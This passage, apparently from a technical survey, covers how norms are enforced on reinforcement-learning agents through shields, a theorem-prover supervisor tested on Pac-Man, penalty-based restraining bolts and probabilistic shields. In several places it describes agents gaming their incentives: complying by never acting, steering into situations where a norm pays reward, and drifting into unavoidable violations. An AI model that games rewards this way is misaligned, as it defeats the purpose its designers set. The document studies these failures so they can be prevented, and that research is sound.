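The deadline also restores some protection against the violation itself, because the shield must block any violation after which the agent might be unable to compensate in time. For example, if the fine for overspending a budget is due within a month, the shield would let the agent overspend only if it was certain to have the money to pay the fine by then.

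Suppose that after entering the zone, the warehouse robot must report the entry at a terminal within k steps instead of sounding a horn. The terminal is three moves from the zone and may be busy for up to three steps when the robot arrives, so in the worst case the robot reports six steps after the violation. If k is 6, the shield lets the robot go to the junction and risk having to enter the zone. If k is 5, the zone is a losing state, and so is the junction, because the environment can force the robot from the junction into the zone. The shield then keeps the robot in the bay, even though the specification no longer prohibits entering the zone.

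## Shields that consult a deontic reasoner at each step

The warehouse shield keeps the robot in its bay because no route to the shelf guarantees compliance. The normative supervisor, which made the pacifist merchant behave as intended, would let the robot leave. Each time the agent has to act, the supervisor runs the theorem prover SPINdle on the current state and the norms, rather than solving a game in advance (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*).

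### From a state to a list of actions

The supervisor receives the current state and the possible actions before the agent's learned policy chooses one. It then works in five steps:

1. It translates the state into facts, such as the positions of the agent and of everyone nearby.
2. It translates the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic. To keep the theory small, it includes only those constitutive norms that matter in the current state.
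3. SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
4. If one action is obligatory, the supervisor returns only that action. Otherwise it returns every possible action that is not forbidden.
5. The policy picks the action with the highest expected return from this list.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man collects food pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts are scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The simplest set of norms, called "vegan", forbids eating ghosts.

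Pac-Man can only stop or move in one of four directions, so constitutive norms have to specify which moves count as eating a ghost. Suppose Pac-Man is in cell (2, 3) and a scared ghost is in cell (2, 5). If Pac-Man moves north to (2, 4), the ghost may move there at the same time. The theory therefore counts a move north as eating whenever a scared ghost is one step away from the cell to the north. SPINdle then uses the prohibition on eating to derive a prohibition on moving north.

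Sometimes every possible action is forbidden. The supervisor then looks for a "lesser evil" by testing the actions one at a time. It adds O(a) to the facts for each action a, runs SPINdle again, and computes

score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated.

The added fact defeats the rules that forbid a, so an action scores lower the more prohibitions it conflicts with. The supervisor returns the actions with the highest score, and the policy chooses among them. Neufeld and colleagues took this idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas. His principle was to prefer the command that conflicts with the fewest others.

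This score gives serious and trivial prohibitions the same weight. It also depends on how the engineer writes the norms, because splitting one prohibition into two rules makes breaking it look worse.

### Results in the maze

The maze had 97 food pellets, and the ghosts moved at random. The agent trained on 250 games and learned to hunt scared ghosts. Each test consisted of 1,000 games.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
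|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 | 870 |
| Eat no ghosts ("vegan") | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
| Eat no blue ghosts ("vegetarian") | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 790 |
| Vegan, and eat no power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, and stay out of the regions around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43, and Pac-Man won almost as many games as before. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this norm leaves Pac-Man without a lawful action in only two kinds of position: between two scared ghosts, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the entrance. Nearly all the violations in the supervisor's logs were of the first kind. The supervisor had let Pac-Man enter these positions because every move leading to them was lawful.

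The last two rows show attempts to prevent the traps with extra norms. If Pac-Man never eats a power pellet, the ghosts never become scared, so Pac-Man cannot eat them. But forbidding the cells with power pellets also created four more places where a ghost could trap and kill Pac-Man. The policy had learned without this norm, so it often ranked a move into a forbidden cell first. Its second-ranked action was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man might then keep standing still until a ghost arrived. Banning whole regions made winning impossible because some of the food was inside them.

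A game-based shield would have to derive such restrictions itself. If the abstraction let the ghosts move in any direction, the shield might well forbid the power pellets too. An agent that trained with the shield could at least learn routes that avoid the pellets.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested a norm with an exception that depends on the past. Once Pac-Man has eaten one ghost, it may eat any others. The supervisor stores the first violation as a fact. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man violated the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. They suspect that the reward for the additional ghosts taught the agent to get trapped more often. The increase from at most 43 violations under the plain vegan norm could be due to chance, but an agent that is rewarded after unavoidable violations does have an incentive to get into situations where it can't avoid them.

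There is less evidence on secondary duties. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They applied the rule to one recorded position where Pac-Man had no lawful action left, and the supervisor recommended only "stop". They did not run a batch of games with this rule.

SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and 97 at most, to reach its conclusions from theories that rarely had more than 50 rules. Finding a lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average. These times are short enough for Pac-Man, but Neufeld and colleagues warn that the delay could be a problem for agents that must react quickly or process a lot of data.

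### The one-way lane

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, illustrates the problem with judging one action at a time. A self-driving car takes a one-way road that leads to a private road. There, it can either enter the private road or reverse illegally, so it violates a norm whatever it does.

With a few details added, the example allows a direct comparison with a game-based shield. Suppose the car starts at a junction and can take either a one-way lane three cells long or a longer ring road. It cannot stop in the lane because other cars are behind it. An attendant at the end of the lane might wave it through, which makes entering the private road lawful. If the car enters without permission, it must at least drive at walking pace.

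A shield for the two prohibitions has to assume that the attendant might not wave. The elimination procedure therefore removes the last cell of the lane in round 1, the middle cell in round 2 and the first cell in round 3. The junction stays in the winning region because the ring road is safe.

| Situation | Normative supervisor | Game-based shield |
|---|---|---|
| The car is at the junction | Allows both routes, so the policy takes the shorter lane | Allows only the ring road |
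| The car is at the end of the lane and the attendant does not wave | Offers entering at walking pace or reversing, which break one norm each | Has no action to allow |
| The car is at the end of the lane and the attendant waves | Allows entering at any speed | Allows entering, but would never have let the car get this far |
| The owner opens the private road to everyone during the trip | Applies the new permission at the next step | Keeps blocking the lane until a program has solved a new game |

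The supervisor handles the exception, the secondary duty and the change of norms, but it lets the car commit a violation that it could have avoided at the junction. The shield prevents that violation, but it cannot help if the car is already in the lane, for example because the abstraction was wrong.

### Training with the supervisor's verdicts

The agent can gain some foresight by learning from the supervisor. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) trains the agent with a penalty of −1 for each action that SPINdle classifies as forbidden. These penalties form a second reward function, separate from the reward for the task, so the agent learns to estimate both the future reward and the future penalties for every action. In one version of the method, it first keeps the actions with the best penalty estimate, then picks the one with the best reward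 estimate. A car trained this way can learn that taking the lane at the junction leads to a violation.

The designer does not have to tune the size of the penalty. Multiplying every penalty by ten would also multiply each policy's expected penalty by ten, so the policies would keep the same order.

Neufeld tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man with a 5 × 3 grid, one ghost and 11 food pellets. The agents trained on 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games.

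| Trained with verdicts | Supervisor active in the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but made the agent play badly, while training alone produced good play but left 142 violations. The agent that combined them won the most games and scored highest, and it ate one ghost by accident. Pac-Man collided with the ghost just as he ate the power pellet, so the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor approved the move.

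The results were less clear in a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agent estimated rewards and penalties from a few features of the state. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts with the supervisor alone, 34 with training alone and 21 with both. These figures are for a version that used a weighted sum of the two estimates. The version that always put the norms first stayed in its starting position, where it could not violate them.

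The features caused another problem when Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts. SPINdle handled the permission correctly, but the agent kept avoiding both ghosts because its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. An agent can learn a norm only if it can observe the differences the norm depends on. With a separate feature for each colour, the agent ate about 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

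### Counting violations

Training with verdicts does not teach secondary duties, because every forbidden action gets the same penalty. When Neufeld trained the pacifist merchant with verdicts, it ignored its duty to negotiate and fought the bandits. Fighting and handing over its goods each incurred one penalty point, but fighting let it keep the goods.

The 2024 paper solves this by counting violations. Its method adds the chosen action to the facts, then counts the obligations that SPINdle derives but cannot prove are fulfilled. A merchant that hands over its goods breaks only the norm against being in danger, while one that fights breaks two norms.

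The new definition also helps when there are several ways to comply. The older supervisor could exclude an action only if SPINdle derived a prohibition on it. If a merchant can negotiate by handing over its goods or by singing, neither action is obligatory by itself. Neufeld found no natural way to write this norm for the older supervisor. Under the new definition, either action establishes that the merchant has negotiated, so the supervisor accepts both.

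The agent now chooses an action in three stages. It keeps the actions with the lowest estimated future penalties, narrows these to the ones that break the fewest norms at the current step, and picks the one with the highest expected reward. With this method, the merchant handed over its goods in the dangerous area it could not avoid and stayed out of the other.

Neufeld then changed the map so that a merchant who avoided the second dangerous area would later have to pass through two more. The trained merchant chose to enter the second area, committing one violation to avoid two. The supervisor alone would have forbidden this and so led the merchant into both later areas.

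Neufeld proves that this method minimises the expected "non-compliance count", which is the discounted number of steps with at least one violation. A step that breaks three norms counts the same as a step that breaks one, and the number of norms broken matters only in the second stage, as a tie-breaker. Because of the discounting, later violations count less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation now counts as 1, while two violations ten and eleven steps from now count as 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹, or about 0.66 together. The agent would therefore avoid the one violation now and commit the two later.

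### Computing the verdicts in advance

Training can involve thousands of games, and running a theorem prover at every step slows it down. The 2024 paper therefore introduces a "normative filter", a table that stores the number of violations for every action under every combination of the labels used in the norms. A program fills in the table once, before training, and the agent then looks up the counts at each step. In the merchant game, this reduced training time by about 99.5%.

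The program that builds the filter loops over sets of labels, as FindBadStates does. Unlike a list of bad states, the filter also shows which of several bad actions breaks the fewest norms. However, it is valid for only one set of norms. If they change, the designer has to rebuild it, and an agent that learned from the old verdicts has to train again.

Neufeld notes that neither the supervisor nor the filter can handle obligations about time, because defeasible deontic logic has no temporal operators. If an agent had to return a key within ten steps, an engineer could add a label for the number of steps left, but SPINdle would still find no violation until the time had run out.

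### Agents that learn reasons

The supervisor needs a complete set of norms from the start. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that learns its norms from feedback. When the agent does something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and why. The agent stores this as a defeasible rule, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them". If two rules conflict, it learns from further feedback which one has priority. The underlying logic comes from the philosopher John Horty.

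Dargasz tested the agent in a grid world where a robot delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. The robot must not push anyone off the bridge, and it must rescue people who fall into the water. To enforce the prohibition, a filter blocks any move that a neural network predicts would push someone. A filter can block actions but does not teach an agent how to carry out a rescue that takes many steps, so for rescues a second policy, trained only to reach people in the water, takes control from the delivery policy. Dargasz notes that if a person in the water is stuck but not drowning, the duty to rescue them is a liveness property.

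In 1,000 test runs, the robot delivered every parcel and made a rescue in all 631 runs where someone was in the water. In 44 runs, the duty to rescue conflicted with the duty not to push people off the bridge, and each time the robot pushed someone off on its way to the rescue. The judge had taught it to put rescue first, so the result shows that the robot follows its rules but not that the rules are good.

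A second agent, trained on a weighted sum of rewards, did better on this map. It delivered every parcel, carried out a rescue in all 874 runs that needed one, and pushed nobody. It had learned that there was enough time to let the bridge clear first, and it waited at the spot where one of the people always fell in. Dargasz argues that these habits would fail elsewhere. This is plausible but untested, because the method used to train this agent does not work when events are random.

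The reason-based agent did face random events. Dargasz started it 1,000 times in a situation where the duties conflicted. It saved 761 people when a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, and 413 when the chance was 30%. In both cases it pushed someone off the bridge in about 450 runs, because its rules do not take probabilities into account.

Training with the filter mattered in another test, as it had in Pac-Man. On a map with two bridges, a person stood permanently on the one that offered the shorter route. A robot trained without the filter made no deliveries in 1,000 runs once the filter was active, because it kept trying to cross the blocked bridge. A robot trained with the filter delivered every parcel using the other bridge.

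The moral judge in all these tests was a program with fixed rules. Dargasz envisages people in this role, but nobody has yet shown in this setting that people would give feedback consistent enough for the agent to learn from.

### Advisers, modules and guards

Alcaraz's 2026 Pinocchio pipeline uses formal argumentation instead of a single set of ranked rules. Advisers put forward arguments about what the agent should do, and some arguments defeat others. The outcome guides a reinforcement learning agent, much as SPINdle's conclusions do in Neufeld's method. Alcaraz tested the pipeline's components in experiments.

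Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend Dargasz's approach to AI agents of almost any design, including language models. Their architecture, GRACE, has three modules:

- The Moral Module derives from reasons which types of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which looks for the most useful action of a permissible type.
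- The Guard blocks actions that do not fit any permissible type.

A Moral Advisor, such as a user or a committee of experts, corrects the Moral Module case by case. The paper's main example is an AI therapist that must keep its patients' secrets but may have to disclose a risk of self-harm.

A type of action such as "assess the risk of self-harm" can take many messages to carry out, so the Guard must judge whether the next message belongs to a permissible course of action. Jahn and colleagues call this non-trivial when outcomes are uncertain. They leave the Guard's design open and allow temporal formulas to describe the types of action. If such a formula is a safety property and a suitable abstraction exists, the Guard could be a game-based shield. The Moral Module would then work out which formula is in force, including exceptions and secondary duties, and the shield would supply the foresight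 that the normative supervisor lacks. This combination could still fail after a sudden change, because a new formula might come into force when the agent is already outside that formula's winning region.

GRACE is so far mainly a design. Jahn and colleagues work through the therapist example on paper and leave empirical evaluation to later work, although they mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models.

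## Ranking violations instead of forbidding them

An agent that learns from the normative supervisor's counts of violations treats all norms as equally important. A restraining bolt gives each norm its own reward or penalty, so the agent can learn that some violations are worse than others. The original version gives the agent extra reward for satisfying temporal formulas, while the version in Neufeld and colleagues' 2024 paper penalizes it for violating norms.

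### A penalty for each violation

For a normative restraining bolt, the designer writes each norm as a violation specification, such as F(q ∧ ¬p) for O(p|q), and gives it a penalty. A program turns the formula into an automaton that reaches a final state when the agent violates the norm, and subtracts the penalty from the reward each time this happens. The learner observes the automata's states along with the environment's, so it can tell, for example, that it has a key out and a deadline to meet.

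F(q ∧ ¬p) stays true forever after one violation, so the program has to reset the automaton for later violations to count separately. It returns the automaton to its initial state for most norms, but to the state just before the violation for a maintenance obligation, because that duty is still in force. A robot that must keep its doors locked until arrival therefore commits a new violation at every step with the doors open.

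The reset works less well for achievement obligations. A robot that misses the deadline for returning a key is penalised once, and the automaton then resets until the next loan. After that, the robot has no incentive to return the key unless the designer adds a secondary norm.

Separate penalties can express the three grades of behaviour that a safety property cannot. The pacifist merchant lost 5 points for being in a dangerous area and another 120 if it was attacked there and did not hand over its goods. It lost nothing by staying out, 5 points by entering and handing over its goods, and 125 by entering and fighting. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant handed over its goods in the area it could not avoid and stayed out of the other. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the other area, because it had already violated the prohibition.

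Exceptions refund the penalty for a violation. The merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood but got them back if it was carrying no wood. In a third test, a 50-point penalty for not reaching the market by sunset made the merchant take a shorter, less profitable route. The normative supervisor cannot handle this kind of duty.

### Why rewarding compliance fails

The compliance specification G(q → p) holds as long as q is false, so an agent rewarded for compliance is rewarded even when the norm is not in force. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a short account by the method's inventors, gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians at a crossing. The car collects this reward wherever there are no pedestrians, which gives it an incentive never to arrive.

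Neufeld and colleagues use a small map to show that sometimes no reward for compliance works. A merchant earns 50 points for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item it delivers, with a discount factor of 0.9. It must not cut wood, and it receives r points for every step at which it has complied.

- Cutting wood gains 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later. To make obedience pay, r must exceed 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1.
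- The merchant can also stay in a dangerous area and fail to escape 15 times, which costs it 50 points at the end but earns the compliance reward for 15 steps instead of 10. To make delivery pay better than this, r must be below 60.0.

If the merchant instead loses r points for cutting wood, r must still exceed 103.1 but has no upper limit, because staying in danger earns nothing.

Rewarding compliance only when the norm is in force can encourage an agent to seek out situations where the norm applies. For example, a car rewarded for each stop at an occupied crossing could increase its total reward by driving round the block to encounter more pedestrians.

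### Computing the penalties

In the 2024 paper, the designers found the penalties by trial and error. In the 2025 paper, the designer ranks the norms and a program computes the penalties. Neufeld and colleagues call the result an ordered normative restraining bolt.

Each norm has its own reward function, which gives −1 for every violation. A policy π has a vector V(π) of expected returns, one for each norm and one for the task. The best policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of the highest-ranked norm. Among the policies that achieve this, it minimises violations of the next norm, and so on down the ranking. This order is lexicographic. The task reward matters only for choosing between policies that are equally good on every norm.

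The program looks for weights that make an ordinary learner find this policy:

1. Convex hull value iteration finds every policy that is optimal for some choice of positive weights. Ordinary value iteration stores one number per state, while this version stores a set of vectors.
2. The program picks the policy π* from this set that is best according to the ranking.
3. A linear program finds the weights w with the smallest sum for which w·V(π*) ≥ w·V(π) + ε for every other policy π in the set. The task has weight 1, and ε is a small positive margin.

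Neufeld and colleagues prove that every strict ranking of the norms has a best policy, even if the norms conflict, and that any policy optimal under the computed weights is a best one. No ranking is needed if every state has an action that is optimal for all the norms, because a single policy then minimises the violations of each norm.

These theorems guarantee the lowest possible discounted count of violations, which may be more than zero. The ranking is also absolute, so the agent would accept any number of violations of a lower-ranked norm to slightly reduce the expected violations of a higher-ranked one.

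### Three more journeys for the merchant

| Norms | Weights | Training episodes | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset; below that, stay out of danger | 15.5 and 57.5 | 10,000 | Crosses one dangerous area and avoids the second |
| Stay out of danger; if attacked there, hand over the goods | 2.9 and 67.7 | 5,000 | Hands over its goods in the first area and avoids the second |
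| Do not cut wood; from step 15, cutting is permitted when carrying none | 88.1, with a refund of 88.1 | 5,000 | Leaves the first tree, cuts the second, then stops cutting |

In the first test, the higher-ranked norm has the smaller weight, probably because the rewards at the market already draw the merchant there, while the weight for danger has to outweigh the extra resources along the dangerous route. A weight therefore does not show how important a norm is, and the program must recompute it if the map or the task reward changes.

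When staying out of danger was the only norm, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. In the first test, it left only because a higher-ranked norm required it to reach the market. In the second test, which had no such norm, the designers made the merchant keep moving towards the market.

The third test shows how norms can change during a run. The agent keeps a separate estimate of future violations for each norm, so a designer can switch a norm off by setting its weight to zero. This may require running the linear program again, but not the much slower first step. Exceptions need care, because if a designer suspended the ban on cutting wood but forgot the refund, the merchant would earn 88.1 points for each tree it cut while carrying no wood.

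The first test used a small grid and two norms, and computing its weights took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is more than a million for four actions and ten states. Value iteration also needs the environment's transition probabilities, although the learner that uses the weights does not.

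### Least-violating plans

A designer with a model of the environment can compute a plan without any learning. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, assign a reward to each LTL formula and search a deterministic model for the trace with the highest total. In their example, a car leaves its lane to pass a parked car because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane. The reward depends only on whether a formula is satisfied, so once the car has left its lane, it earns no reward under the lane rule for returning.

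*Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) studies the same problem for safety rules. Its measure, the level of unsafety, is described in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) as the smallest number of states that must be deleted from a path for the path to satisfy the rule. A car that spends three states outside its lane has a level of 3, and returning sooner would lower it.

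The book's example ranks four traffic rules. Avoiding collisions comes first and staying on the road second, while keeping a distance from other vehicles and staying in lane share the lowest level. The planner compares paths to the destination by their violations at each level in turn, then by length. For many rules about the present and next step, this is an ordinary shortest-path problem on a graph no larger than the original. Formulas of this kind can express all the rules of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars.

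The book warns against scoring by how wide a margin the car keeps a rule, instead of counting violations. For example, a car that maximised its distance from other vehicles might leave the road to do so.

Minimum-violation planning has worked outside simulation. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), an autonomous golf cart used it to overtake a stalled vehicle and return to its lane. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines how far and for how long a vehicle breaks a rule into one measure.

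### Ranked norms in the warehouse

The warehouse robot must stay out of the zone and must sound its horn if it is in the zone. Since a pallet may block the aisle, the robot needs a strategy that responds to what it finds. A program can compute the best outcome that the robot can guarantee from each state. The best outcome has the fewest entries into the zone, with ties broken first by the fewest entries without the horn and then by the fewest moves to the shelf. Refilling the horn counts as one move.

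| Position | Horn full | Horn empty |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Junction, aisle clear | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Junction, aisle blocked | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Bay | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 4) |

If the robot is in the bay with an empty horn, leaving at once guarantees only (1, 1, 3), so it refills first. At the junction it takes the aisle if it is clear, and otherwise drives through the zone with its horn sounding. The designer gets this intended behaviour without adding an exception to the prohibition or working out from the map where the robot might be forced into the zone.

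The program has to minimise the cost from every state, not just from the bay. The worst case from the bay already includes one entry into the zone, so a robot that always drives through the zone with its horn sounding also guarantees (1, 0, 3) from the bay.

The table also applies only if the robot must reach the shelf. Otherwise the best strategy would be to wait in the bay, which violates neither norm. Someone therefore has to rank delivery above the prohibition, as in the merchant's first test.

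With learned penalties, the result depends on how often the pallet blocks the aisle. Suppose the robot loses one point per step and the pallet blocks the aisle with probability p. Going through the zone saves one step when the aisle is clear, so the penalty for entering must exceed 1. Refilling the horn takes one step and prevents a silent entry with probability p, so the penalty for a silent entry must exceed 1/p, which is 20 points if p is 5%. If pallets later become rarer and the robot keeps learning with the same penalty, it may stop refilling its horn.

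### Obligations derived from utility

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas instead define obligations by expected utility. In their expected act utilitarian deontic logic, an agent ought to ensure something if every action with the highest expected utility guarantees it. A "strategic" obligation applies the same idea to whole policies. An obligation can include a probability, as in "with probability at least 0.75, never fly over the playground".

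To check whether an agent has a strategic obligation, a program computes the optimal policy, deletes from the model every action that policy doesn't take, and tests whether the formula holds in what remains. The published examples took 21 to 25 seconds each on a model with 50,000 states.

This definition makes obligations depend on the reward, so the delivery robot whose reward left out the traffic code ought, in this sense, to cross on red. This dependence makes the check useful, because the designer can use it to find out that the reward does not produce the intended norm.

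Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate the utility underlying the norm from the utility of the task. They never specify the norm's utility, and point out that doing so might require a logical description of good behaviour in the first place. In practice, both papers treat the formula as a constraint and look for a high-reward policy that satisfies it.

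Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from the policy with the highest reward and adjust its action probabilities. While the chance of compliance is below the threshold, they change the probabilities in the direction that raises it fastest. Once it is above the threshold, they change them to raise the reward. They tested this on a drone carrying a heart to a hospital in high wind. The best policy without the obligation had an expected utility of 142. The adjusted policy avoided the playground with a probability of about 0.75 and had a utility of almost 120.

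Agents then explored 24 random grid worlds with unknown rewards while a shield blocked violations. They were supposed to have at least a 0.75 probability of avoiding coins. The average probability rose during training but levelled off below that threshold. When the agents learned only from the reward and relied on the shield alone to prevent violations, their policies would have complied less than 20% of the time without the shield.

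Makarova and Abbas instead change the policy one state at a time. In each state, their algorithm picks the action with the highest utility among those that keep the probability of compliance above the threshold. They prove that it ends with a policy that no permitted change in a single state can improve, though a better policy may exist. In tests on models with four and six states, the algorithm sometimes stopped without finding the best policy. Adding random changes helped, but on the harder task at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

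The proof also has a gap, because the algorithm checks the threshold at the state it is changing rather than at the start state. Suppose a robot must reach a goal with probability at least 0.4. It gets to a doorway with probability 0.5 and is otherwise stuck. At the doorway, one action succeeds with probability 0.9, and a more rewarding one succeeds with probability 0.5. The algorithm allows the more rewarding action because 0.5 is above 0.4, but the probability of reaching the goal from the start state drops from 0.45 to 0.25. Checking the probability from the start state after every change would fix this.

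### A shield for some norms and penalties for others

Methods that rank violations can express secondary duties and settle conflicts, but an agent has to violate norms to learn from penalties. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent lost a point whenever it slipped into lava. Without a shield, it learned to reach its goal reasonably well but kept slipping throughout training. With shields that tolerated a small risk, it slipped only a few times. Optimality is also hard to obtain in practice, because the theorems about ordered bolts hold for any finite model but computing the weights is feasible only for small ones.

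A designer can combine the two methods by shielding the norms that the agent must never violate and penalising violations of the rest. The learner looks for the policy with the best balance of reward and penalties among those the shield allows. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends a similar division, with strict limits where one violation would be catastrophic and penalties where a rule expresses a preference or the agent can recover. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses such a division for a simulated aircraft. A shield enforces the limits whose violation would mean physical failure, while the reward discourages leaving the preferred ranges of altitude, speed and flight angle.

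Designers with a full model can also compute such a combination without learning. The method in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) looks for a controller that always satisfies a hard specification and satisfies weighted soft ones as well as possible. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) adds strict priorities and lets the designer list weaker versions of each soft rule.

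In the warehouse, shielding the primary norm keeps the robot in the bay. The designer can instead shield the secondary norm, G(zone → horn), and penalise every entry into the zone. The shield then makes the robot fill its horn before it leaves, however rare the pallets are, so it never enters the zone silently, even in training. A penalty of just over one point is enough to make the robot prefer the aisle when the aisle is clear. The robot will still enter the zone unnecessarily while it learns, so this approach is acceptable only if entering with the horn sounding is tolerable.

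A ranking can also help when the shield's model is wrong and the shield has no action left to allow. The 2025 review describes a hybrid controller that strictly enforces a limit while it can and otherwise minimises a penalty for exceeding it. A shield for norms could similarly switch to the least-violating action, so a robot that ends up in a forbidden area would at least sound its horn.

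## Limits that remain for norms that fit

Even when a norm is a safety property and its formula and shield are correct, the result can still disappoint the people who wanted the norm, in the simplest case because the agent does nothing.

### Compliance by inaction

The robot at the kerb can obey G ¬(road ∧ red) by staying at the kerb for ever. An agent that never acts breaks no prohibition on acting, which is why the pacifist merchant stayed at home. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that designers commonly count "taking no action" as an action, so a shield for a prohibition will often allow the agent to do nothing.

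An agent cannot satisfy some safety properties by doing nothing. For example, a tank runs dry if nobody refills it, and a robot that has borrowed a key must return it by the deadline. But the agent controls what triggers many duties, so the robot can avoid having to return a key by not borrowing one.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of compliance in Frozen Lake, a test where an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. They computed the shields from recorded runs. When there were few recorded runs, the shielded agents avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded agents did not reach it either, and they took unsafe actions.

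A reward for reaching the goal gives the agent an incentive to move, but it is harder to give it an incentive to serve the norm's purpose. People knock before entering a room so that whoever is inside can say no. The order rule ¬enter W knock requires only a knock, so a robot that loses a point per step will knock and open the door in the same step. The designer can add a five-second wait, and then a rule against entering after a refusal. Each addition closes one gap, but the agent still picks whichever action earns the most reward among those the shield allows.

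Training under a shield doesn't instil the norm either. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the video game Snake. The shielded agents did better during training, but in most experiments they learned less safe policies than agents trained without a shield. This happened even when the shielded agents lost points for every action the shield blocked.

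### Allowing a small risk

In a worst-case game, a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a likely one. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that an ordinary shield may therefore block most actions. For example, a hospital robot that must never bump into a patient could hardly move, since anyone nearby might stumble into its path.

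One remedy is to change the rule. Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count an inevitable collision as the agent's violation if someone else caused it. This suits many norms, because people rarely blame a driver whose parked car is hit.

Another remedy is to allow some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) treats safety as a matter of degree. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, a program computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps:

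x₀(s) = 0 and xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

except that x is always 1 in unsafe states. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The shield allows an action a if its own sum is at most a threshold ε.

In one test, a drone had to deliver a parcel without hitting a building, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would displace it. The shields looked 20 steps ahead. With the risk threshold ε set to 0, the drone took a long detour round a building. With ε at 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. At these settings it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or with none. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes.

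### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each decision does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a robot is allowed to break a rule with probability at most 0.1 over four steps. At each step it can choose a safe action or one that breaks the rule with probability 0.1. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the robot could choose the safe action from then on. It allows the risky action again at each later step because it ignores risks already taken. A robot that chooses the risky action every time breaks the rule with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

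Könighofer and colleagues, who give this example, accept the drawback because methods that track past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute. The effect grows over longer runs. If each step carries an independent risk p, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | almost 100% |
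| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. On an endless run, any fixed risk per step makes a violation certain, so these shields look only a limited number of steps ahead.

The lookahead then has to be long enough. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, and the other gave a higher reward but was dangerous. The shield had a 5% threshold. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and no run was unsafe.

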